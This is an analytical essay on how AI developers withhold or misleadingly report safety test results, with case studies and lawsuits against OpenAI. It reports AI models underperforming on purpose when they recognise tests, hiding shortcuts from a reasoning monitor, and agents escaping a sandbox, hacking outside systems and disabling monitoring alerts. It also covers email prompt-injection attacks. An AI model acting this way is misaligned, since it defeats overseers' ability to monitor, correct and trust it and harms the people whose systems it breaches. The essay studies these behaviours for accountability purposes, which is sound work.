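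Google eventually reported on all four dangers in the table above, so it had delayed the results rather than withheld them. In the first weeks, nobody outside the company could have known which it was doing, and Google's safety framework gave little reassurance that the results would appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the written policies of 12 companies and scored their commitments to share test results from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments in some circumstances but did not commit to publishing results. By reporting on all four dangers, Google published more than its framework required.

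In the 2026 survey, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers all four dangers but refers readers to the report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more details of the evaluations. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their summaries by the time they release a model.

The closest parallel in the 2026 survey is DeepSeek's V4, released that spring. By 3 June, the Future of Life Institute had found no mention of any test of V4 for the dangers the institute tracks. The same was true of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. These gaps are wider than Google's was, because no results had followed by the time the survey closed. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1, published in 2025, also contained nothing on safety evaluations.

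### Four reasons for a gap

Suppose that a system card contains nothing about biological weapons. There are four likely explanations:

1. the developer never ran the test;
2. it ran the test and did not report the result;
3. it reported the result only to a government;
4. it held the result back because the details could help an attacker.

In the first case there is no result to withhold. In the others, the developer has withheld something from the public if the result was bad, though perhaps for a good reason. The explanations can overlap, since a developer may give a government details that are too dangerous to publish.

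An outsider who has only the card usually can't tell these cases apart. The Future of Life Institute says it has the same difficulty, because companies control what they disclose and this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety practice. Its questionnaire helped a little. Z.ai replied that it had not commissioned any outside safety testing before release, so it had no results from such testing to disclose. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not reply.

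The hardest omission to detect is a result that the developer obtained but withheld. Outsiders generally learn of one through a leak, an employee or a lawsuit, as with some of the allegations against OpenAI. A company's earlier promises can narrow the possibilities. If its framework commits it to testing every major model for the ability to help with biological weapons, and a model's card reports no such result, the company has either skipped a promised test or withheld the result, and either is a fair reason to question it.

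When a government tests a model, outsiders may learn that the test took place but not what it found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 names the American and British government testing centres among its evaluators. But OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings publicly, citing some of the two centres' work as an example. Some of this information is later published in summary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of this kind, brings together two years of testing.

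DeepSeek and Mistral may also have told governments more than they told the public. China requires security assessments before companies launch certain AI services, and a company whose model falls under the EU's rules on systemic risk may have to report to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the severe risks of advanced models, so a Chinese filing might not mention biological weapons.

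The fourth explanation is the easiest for a developer to show. Under STREAM, a developer should leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that a result exists and that somebody outside the company has seen it. If the report omits the subject entirely, readers cannot tell whether the developer is being cautious or concealing something.

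Developers could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in one line for each type of test whether they ran it, who received the result and whether they held anything back as hazardous. Readers couldn't easily check these lines, but a false one would expose the company to the rules on misrepresentation, which usually don't apply to silence. Outsiders can also test a released model themselves, which may show what it can do but not what the developer knew.

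### How good are the reasons for saying less?

Some omissions are clearly justified. The details could help an attacker, and publishing test questions can spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. Describing safeguards can also do harm because, as Kale and colleagues point out, a card that helps a careful customer find a well-protected image generator also helps an offender find an unprotected one.

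These arguments apply to particular details and don't justify silence about a whole subject. They also don't explain why developers leave out the temperature, the limit on answer length or the number of runs, none of which would help anybody make a pathogen. Time pressure is a more plausible explanation. McCaslin and colleagues note that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work to aggressive commercial schedules, and they offer a three-page template to make reporting quicker. A developer that has already run a test should know most of what the template requires, so filling it in should take far less effort than the test did.

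A developer may also skip an expensive test because it has already tested a more capable model. This is sensible if the two models are similar enough and the card explains the comparison. It is less convincing if the new model has extra tools or weaker safeguards, which could make it more dangerous in practice even though it is less capable overall.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models, because those customers decide how to use a model and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a handful of companies that privately decide what is safe. Outsiders can run many tests on a downloaded model that they can't run on a closed one, but only after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies. A malicious user can also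 leave out the safety controls that a responsible business would add. If anything, this makes it more important for the developer to test such a model and report the results before releasing it.

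## How can a published safety result mislead without being false?

A developer can report on a danger and still mislead readers about it. The score may come from a test run with little effort or from a version of the model that few attackers would encounter, and the developer may have judged the score by a standard it never stated. The best-known examples date from 2024 and 2025. Later accounts have simplified several of them, so the original papers are a better basis for judging who misled readers.

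### Tests that bring out too little

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accuses Meta of very poor elicitation in some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated one set more carefully, the score rose from 5% to 100%.

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) is a suite of tests that Meta ran on models from several companies. In one group of tests, the model reads the source code of a short program and must supply an input that overflows the memory set aside for that input, so that the program prints a score it could not normally print. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

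Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, then repeated the tests. They let the models reason at length and gave them a debugger, the Python programming language and a tool for browsing the code. The model that reached 100% was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, not one of Meta's own, as a reader of Stein-Perlman's summary might assume. Its average scores were:

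| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Reasoning and tools | 71% | 100% | 100% |

Meta had reported 5% for the same prompt. Here we can tell what caused the rise, unlike in the invented case of the model that scored 12% and 61%, because one attempt with tools scored far higher than twenty without them. Even the 20% overstates how well the models did with Meta's prompt, since all the points they earned with it in these reruns were for partial solutions.

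A small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with tools and twenty attempts. After Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, the score rose to 72%.

None of this proved that the models were dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers much, and Stein-Perlman agrees that the model had no dangerous hacking ability. Meta was probably right about the 2024 models, but for a bad reason, and the same reasoning could have cleared a dangerous model.

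A higher score is also not always more accurate. On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76%, but some of the programs were easy to crash in a way the designers had not intended. Once Glazunov and Brand fixed this, the model's best score fell to 55%.

Stein-Perlman's other main example concerns RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means matching a good solution by the task's author. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to count several attempts and got about 0.72. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and discloses that Google had corrected the figure using METR's method.

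Under that method, the model has 32 hours for each task and can divide them among many short attempts, of which only the best counts. In Google's later runs, this could mean the best of 43 attempts lasting 45 minutes each. One task hides the score from the model, so the model had no way to pick its best attempt, and Google used the average instead. Counting only the best attempt seems fair if whoever is using the model can tell which attempt was best.

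The correction was incomplete. The card's text still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance and described it as far from matching people. Both figures could be accurate, since a typical attempt may be poor even when the best of many is good, but the card did not explain this.

Anthropic's scores on part of RE-Bench raise a similar doubt. It reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version, but METR had already obtained 0.51 with that previous version. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models, so a reader who took Anthropic's scores as a measure of progress would have overlooked the larger effect of differences in testing.

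### Conclusions without a threshold

A developer that writes "12%, below our threshold" at least tells readers that a threshold exists. Stein-Perlman complains more broadly that companies often declare a model safe without saying what score would have changed their minds.

In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model scored close to the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain why these scores fell short of showing that they already could. Its Deep Research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI concluded that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks,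 but gave no score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already broken into two of the three.

These conclusions may all have been correct. But a company determined to release its model could have written the same sentences about almost any score, so readers learn very little from them.

Google's treatment of RE-Bench shows how hard it can be to check whether a developer has moved a threshold. In May 2025, Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor scores relative to experts made it unlikely that the model could greatly speed up AI research. It later reported that the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert-written ones, but it reached the same conclusion. This time it said it had set its alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. That reason is sensible, and nothing suggests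 that Google moved the threshold. But Google had not published the number, so outsiders couldn't confirm that it was unchanged.

The same model's hacking results followed a similar pattern. In May it solved four of twelve hard challenges, and Google wrote that it struggled with "most" of them. A later version solved six, and Google changed "most" to "many" but kept the same verdict. Google did disclose that the model had passed an early-warning level for hacking, and that the company was therefore testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. Such a disclosure is useful even if the threshold itself is unpublished.

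There is also a case for setting thresholds very high. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that current tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little use in practice. The same reader could not see why Anthropic, if it held that view, treated one of its new models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe. A company that holds this view could state it in its report so that specialists could dispute it.

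### Which version did the developer test?

A developer usually has several versions of a model to choose from, and the most important difference between them is often whether the safeguards are on. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report results with and without safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, and a test with safeguards estimates how well they work.

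The researchers, who work at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, illustrated the point with four models from 2024. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), they report how well each model answered harmless questions that call for the same knowledge as chemical weapons work, and how often it complied when they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests:

| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
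|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A report that gave only the compliance rates would make o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 was a good deal better at chemistry, so somebody who got past its refusals would have gained more. The harmless questions are only a substitute for testing the models without safeguards, which the researchers could not access.

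A low score from a model with its safeguards on is ambiguous, since the model may have been unable to answer or may have refused. Bowen and colleagues found that Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on, and Google noted that this version refused more often than earlier models. Google also let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on data of their choice, which the researchers say made the safeguards trivial to remove. Meta described some of its test models as "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version, without defining the term, and published nothing on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's card for o1 gave both sets of results.

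Readers often can't tell which version of a model a score describes. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, including whether safeguards were on.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. The best-documented case concerns the quality of answers rather than safety, but the method would work for either. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions there, including Meta, which tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

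Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer, and they tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the organization behind the site is now called, correctly replied that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if they are the usual 95% margins, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average by luck. But a company that makes many attempts can pick the luckiest. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, for the same reason that a pass chosen from five safety tests is such weak evidence.

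The two sides disagree about the size of the real effect. Singh and colleagues give two different figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points with ten versions and, elsewhere, about 50 points with twenty. Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new users vote on the released model. Arena also said that any company could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it would mark some scores as "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes.

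New votes correct a lucky score, but they don't undo the effect of choosing which model to release. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first reply didn't address the fact that a company can submit dozens of models, release the one that does best and withhold the other scores. The released model really is better at winning votes on the site, so its advantage would last, though it may be no better at anything else. Arena considers it good that the site helps companies find their best models.

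In safety testing, this kind of choice can even be a good thing. A developer that tests 27 versions and releases the one with the weakest hacking skills may have made the public safer. But the published score would probably still be too low, because that version scored lowest partly by chance, so the developer should test it again on new tasks, much as Arena collects new votes. Singh and colleagues also warn that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. In a system card, that would be a more serious fault than a score that is too low, because customers would be using a model whose dangers the card doesn't describe.

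### Changing the standard between reports

Readers who compare a company's successive reports may assume that the tests mean the same thing each time. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, "saturated" for the purpose of setting its safety level, meaning that models scored so well that the test could no longer rule out dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman points out that in the next report, on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that these models were below the LAB-Bench threshold without mentioning that it had dismissed the test a few months earlier.

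Anthropic had also once planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task and count a single success as a pass. It argued that somebody could probably improve a model that succeeds one time in ten to succeed much more often. It later counted only one attempt. On a task that a model solves 10% of the time, the same model would pass about 65% of the time under the old rule and 10% under the new one.

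Stein-Perlman allows that some of these changes to tests may be justified, but developers can easily disclose them. In its May 2025 card, Google warned that some of its safety results came from new tests and that readers should not compare them directly with results in earlier cards. A similar sentence about LAB-Bench would have been enough to alert readers, although it would also have given them reason to ask why the test was still included.

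### Measures that improve when behaviour does not

A developer may report real progress on a measure that no longer reflects the danger it is meant to track. Google disclosed an example in October 2026. It had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as earning a good grade without doing the task properly, to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26% and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

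Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 and leaving out 11, and that the signs in its solutions give a fair estimate of the total. By the end it took 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Someone who knew only that talk of shortcuts had fallen by 61% might guess that 39 remained, less than a third of the true number. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. The main change was that it used fewer of the words that would reveal them, so a monitor that searched for those words would have caught fewer and fewer shortcuts.

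Google published all of these figures, so it misled nobody. The run was small and did not contribute to any Google product. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not graded, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

Averages can hide a similar problem. In 2025, Google reported how often three automated attacks, which hid instructions in an email, could trick its models into leaking private information. Two of the attacks worked less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against the previous version, and the third worked more often. The average success rate fell from about 88% to 78%. But an attacker would choose the attack that works best, and the success rate of the best attack rose from 96% to 98%. Google gave the separate figures, and without them the average would have looked like an improvement.

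### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks in ordinary use but in only 1% of the tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of its tests, it will misbehave in 5.5% of them. If a later version differs only in recognizing 90% of its tests, it will misbehave in 1.9%. The developer could truthfully report that misbehaviour in testing had fallen by about two-thirds, although misbehaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

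In May 2025 Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a related ability, working out facts about its own situation and acting on them, for instance by changing a settings file that restricted its tools. The model solved two of eleven challenges. By October 2026, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon had a section headed "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google evidently now thinks it might need to rule out deliberate underperformance as the explanation for a low score on weapons knowledge.

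Testers can look for awareness by reading a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The shortcut figures are a reason to be careful with this method, because the same kind of training pressure could make such remarks rarer without making the model any less aware. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. A model with that much control might recognize a test without revealing this in its reasoning. Comparing a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic ones would be more informative. In the imaginary case, this would show the gap between 1% and 10% directly, provided the realistic tests fooled the model.

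### Have the 2026 reports corrected these faults?

The evidence on whether reporting has improved is mixed. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate section on elicitation, which the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. But Reuel and colleagues found in 2026 that published AI test results in general still usually omitted basic settings, and a review of one of Anthropic's 2026 cards found more examples of known faults.

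In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models themselves. They judged that safety had got worse in several respects, and that the card disclosed this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to UK AI Security Institute tests included in the card. It was also worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling conversations about self-harm.

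This is misleading by emphasis, since a patient reader could find every fact in the card. That makes it milder than leaving the results out, but many people read only the summary of a long document. Readers also need the rates behind "seven times", which could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Those two rises would call for very different responses.

Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about *contamination*, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. Anthropic had also added a background safeguard that weakened the model on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. The safeguard may well prevent harm, but an outsider testing the released model could measure the weakened version and underestimate what the model can do without the safeguard.

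Anthropic was not unusually bad. Simula found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and said that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also published a result that was not reassuring when it raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk in its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Honest mistakes and knowing ones

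A published result that misleadingly makes a model look safe can be an honest error or a deliberate whitewash, depending on what the staff knew when they published it. A better test in the company's files that predated the report and contradicted it would be clear evidence that they knew the report was misleading. An instruction to leave that test's result out would be even clearer evidence.

A company's earlier statements can also show what it knew. Anthropic could not plausibly say that it was unaware of the problem with LAB-Bench, because it had reported the problem itself. This doesn't prove an intent to mislead. Anthropic's staff may have overlooked the earlier remark when writing the second report, or relied mainly on other tests, and a company that wanted to hide the weakness would have done better not to publish it.

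Outside warnings also help show whether a weakness was an innocent oversight. Glazunov and Brand published their results in June 2024. In August, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) again used memory-overflow tests, and concluded that Llama 3 405B did better than the models it was compared with but lacked "breakthrough exploitation capabilities". If Meta's researchers had read the June paper and still relied on bare prompts without saying so, the weakness was not an innocent oversight. But they may have finished testing before June or improved their method, and it isn't possible to tell from the dates alone.

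It also helps to check whether a company's mistakes all make its models look safer. If each error were equally likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous, five in a row would make it look safer only one time in 32. Critics' collections of errors can't provide this evidence, because critics look for errors in one direction. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked".

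Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more inconsistent than deliberately misleading. For a coding benchmark it used to advertise the model, Google sampled several attempts and let the model choose among them, while its first RE-Bench score did not count the best of several. Taken alone, that difference suggests one rule for advertising and another for safety. But in hacking tests of the same model, Google counted a challenge as solved if any one of up to 50 attempts succeeded, which made the model look more dangerous. It also publicly corrected the RE-Bench score to a far less reassuring figure, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to make the model look safe.

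## What have the complaints and lawsuits against OpenAI alleged?

Outsiders seldom learn what a company's staff knew when they made a misleading safety claim, but a lawsuit can force the company to hand over internal documents that would show this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now faces several lawsuits. None of the claims below has gone to trial, so they are allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed them.

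The disputes concern general assurances, such as a promise that OpenAI tests its models in secure conditions, more than published scores. An assurance can mislead in the same way as a selectively reported score.

### California's count of 80 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, or *sandbox*, and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself and doesn't require a misleading statement. Much of the rest of the complaint is about what OpenAI told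 people and what it withheld.

The main charge is that OpenAI gave misleading assurances. California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight during experimental tests, and sandboxes strong enough to stop models from breaking out, while it broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state also objects that OpenAI left out or removed protections during experiments. This objection is weaker, because there are good reasons to test a model with its safeguards off. It matters more whether the sandbox and the monitoring were as good as OpenAI had claimed.

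The state alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. If staff ignored the signs, they had reason to know that the company's assurances were wrong, but if they missed them, they had nothing to withhold, although the claim of constant oversight was still false. OpenAI's account better fits staff having missed the signs, since the company says it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

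The clearest allegation of withholding concerns a number. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or about a third. (Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28.)

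Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, but according to the state, the known incidents include attacks on foreign government databases holding health information, so it isn't safe to assume that the rest were harmless. OpenAI may also have still been investigating the others, or giving the owners of affected systems time to make repairs. Even if OpenAI presented the 27 as examples, it withheld the others, and if it implied that the list was complete, it also told a half-truth.

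Even 80 may be too low. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta pointed to an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can't report an incident that a model has hidden from its monitors.

California comes closest to alleging active concealment when it accuses OpenAI of thwarting the state's investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". When subpoenaed for information, OpenAI allegedly supplied some public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

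Refusing to answer is usually withholding, though a valid subpoena creates a duty to disclose. Active concealment would require more, such as destroying records or redacting incidents without legal grounds. Companies under investigation often contest how much they must hand over, and California sued less than seven weeks after serving a subpoena on 30 September. The state also knows about the 80 incidents because OpenAI disclosed them to it.

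OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the break-in OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company also said it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Boone quotes no explanation from OpenAI for the gap between 80 and 27.

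The published reports did contain bad news. On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement, at least as Xinhua summarizes it, could conclude that no customer's data was involved.

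Bonta uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including the one about disabled monitoring. These disclosures hurt OpenAI's case largely because they seem to contradict its earlier assurances, so the company could have protected itself either by promising less or by publishing less.

### What "fraudulent" means in California

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud claim, because the state need only show that a practice is likely to deceive members of the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the company, or that anyone lost money. Even a true statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to mislead.

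Withholding information is harder to challenge in court than making misleading statements. In *Daugherty v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2006), car owners sued Honda for not telling them about an engine defect that could cause oil leaks. A California appeals court held that failing to disclose a fact is not likely to deceive anyone if the company had no duty to disclose it. Courts have since treated a serious safety hazard as one possible source of such a duty, but they have disagreed about the duty's limits.

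If OpenAI had said nothing about how it tests its models, the 50 or so undisclosed incidents might therefore not be enough for a fraud claim. But it allegedly promised strict control, so the state can argue that the incidents made that promise misleading. California can also challenge nondisclosure itself under the "unfair" part of the law, much as the Federal Trade Commission did in its case over tractors that sprayed hot fuel.

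Private plaintiffs have a harder task because they must show that they lost money or property. On 12 November, four days before California sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI and four other developers under the state's unfair-practices laws, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' public warnings, so their case seems to be more about danger than hidden results.

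### Why California might not rely on SB 53

The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, the state's AI transparency law. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law generally lets it treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. But comparing the two laws suggests several reasons not to build the case on SB 53.

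SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than the law's definition requires. OpenAI could argue that its promises about sandboxes concerned ordinary computer security. The state could reply that a sandbox is also meant to stop a model from escaping human control, which is one of the dangers SB 53 lists. But it would have to win that argument before addressing whether OpenAI misled anyone.

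The agents also ran on experimental models, which SB 53's public reports don't have to cover. The "fraudulent" test has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53.

The remedies differ too. In the unfair competition case, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would total $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and courts can arrive at high counts. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications as separate violations. California also wants orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repay improperly obtained money and give up profits.

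The older law also has a weakness, because it concerns business practices. OpenAI may argue that a technical post about its research was not addressed to customers, or that the post's readers knew no sandbox is perfect.

### Florida's suit over rushed testing

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of "concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings" and deceiving Floridians about ChatGPT. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to users and others, including suicides, violence and children's dependence on the chatbot. A shorter part concerns safety testing.

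Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them personally. The team that assesses catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

Florida alleges that OpenAI overruled a warning, but it does not identify a particular bad test result for GPT-4o that OpenAI kept from the public. A one-week evaluation also produces fewer results to withhold. Cutting the testing short for fear of what it might find would be an example of Katz's concerted ignorance, but the state says managers did it to beat Google. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived customers by telling them that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. This is an allegation of misleading assurance, and proving it will require some standard for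 what "adequate" means.

Florida's clearest example of withholding involves OpenAI's board. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured directors that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of those features. At the same meeting, Altman allegedly failed to mention that OpenAI had released a product without completing a required safety review. Customers did not hear the assurance or learn of the incomplete review, so the episode can support the consumer claim only indirectly, as evidence that management knew of gaps in the reviews.

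OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI, and Florida also alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Even so, a shortfall that large would make the promise misleading if OpenAI never meant to keep it.

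Florida's consumer law is better suited to claims about withheld information than the "fraudulent" part of California's. Under Florida's law, a "representation, omission, or practice" is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding information about the dangers that ChatGPT poses to children, such as addiction and encouragement of self-harm. It seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes any violation where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

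Yet OpenAI had disclosed some of the dangers in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida quotes this warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. The state also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A specialist could have found the warning about crime, but a parent choosing an app for a teenager probably wouldn't have. A company can therefore disclose a danger to one audience while effectively withholding it from another.

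Much of Florida's account of Altman comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article, which drew on more than a hundred interviews. Other parts come from podcasts, news reports and testimony in other lawsuits. These sources give the state reason to demand documents, but a court will want the documents or witnesses whom OpenAI can question.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the day of the filing, according to Fortune (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. In an October statement about those suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, Boone reports. The statement addresses the claims about children but not the allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests.

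### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

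OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that internal experts agreed.

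OpenAI announced the "high" rating itself, so it didn't withhold the worrying result. The main accusation is that it failed to act on that rating as it had promised. The dispute would involve misleading assurance only if OpenAI also wrongly claimed to be following its framework. SB 53 prohibits both failing to follow the framework and wrongly claiming to follow it, but the law's good-faith exception could excuse only the claim.

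Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had always read the documents this way, because it explained its reading in the report on the model that benefited from it. The same problem arises when a developer says its 50% threshold was always meant for bare tests.

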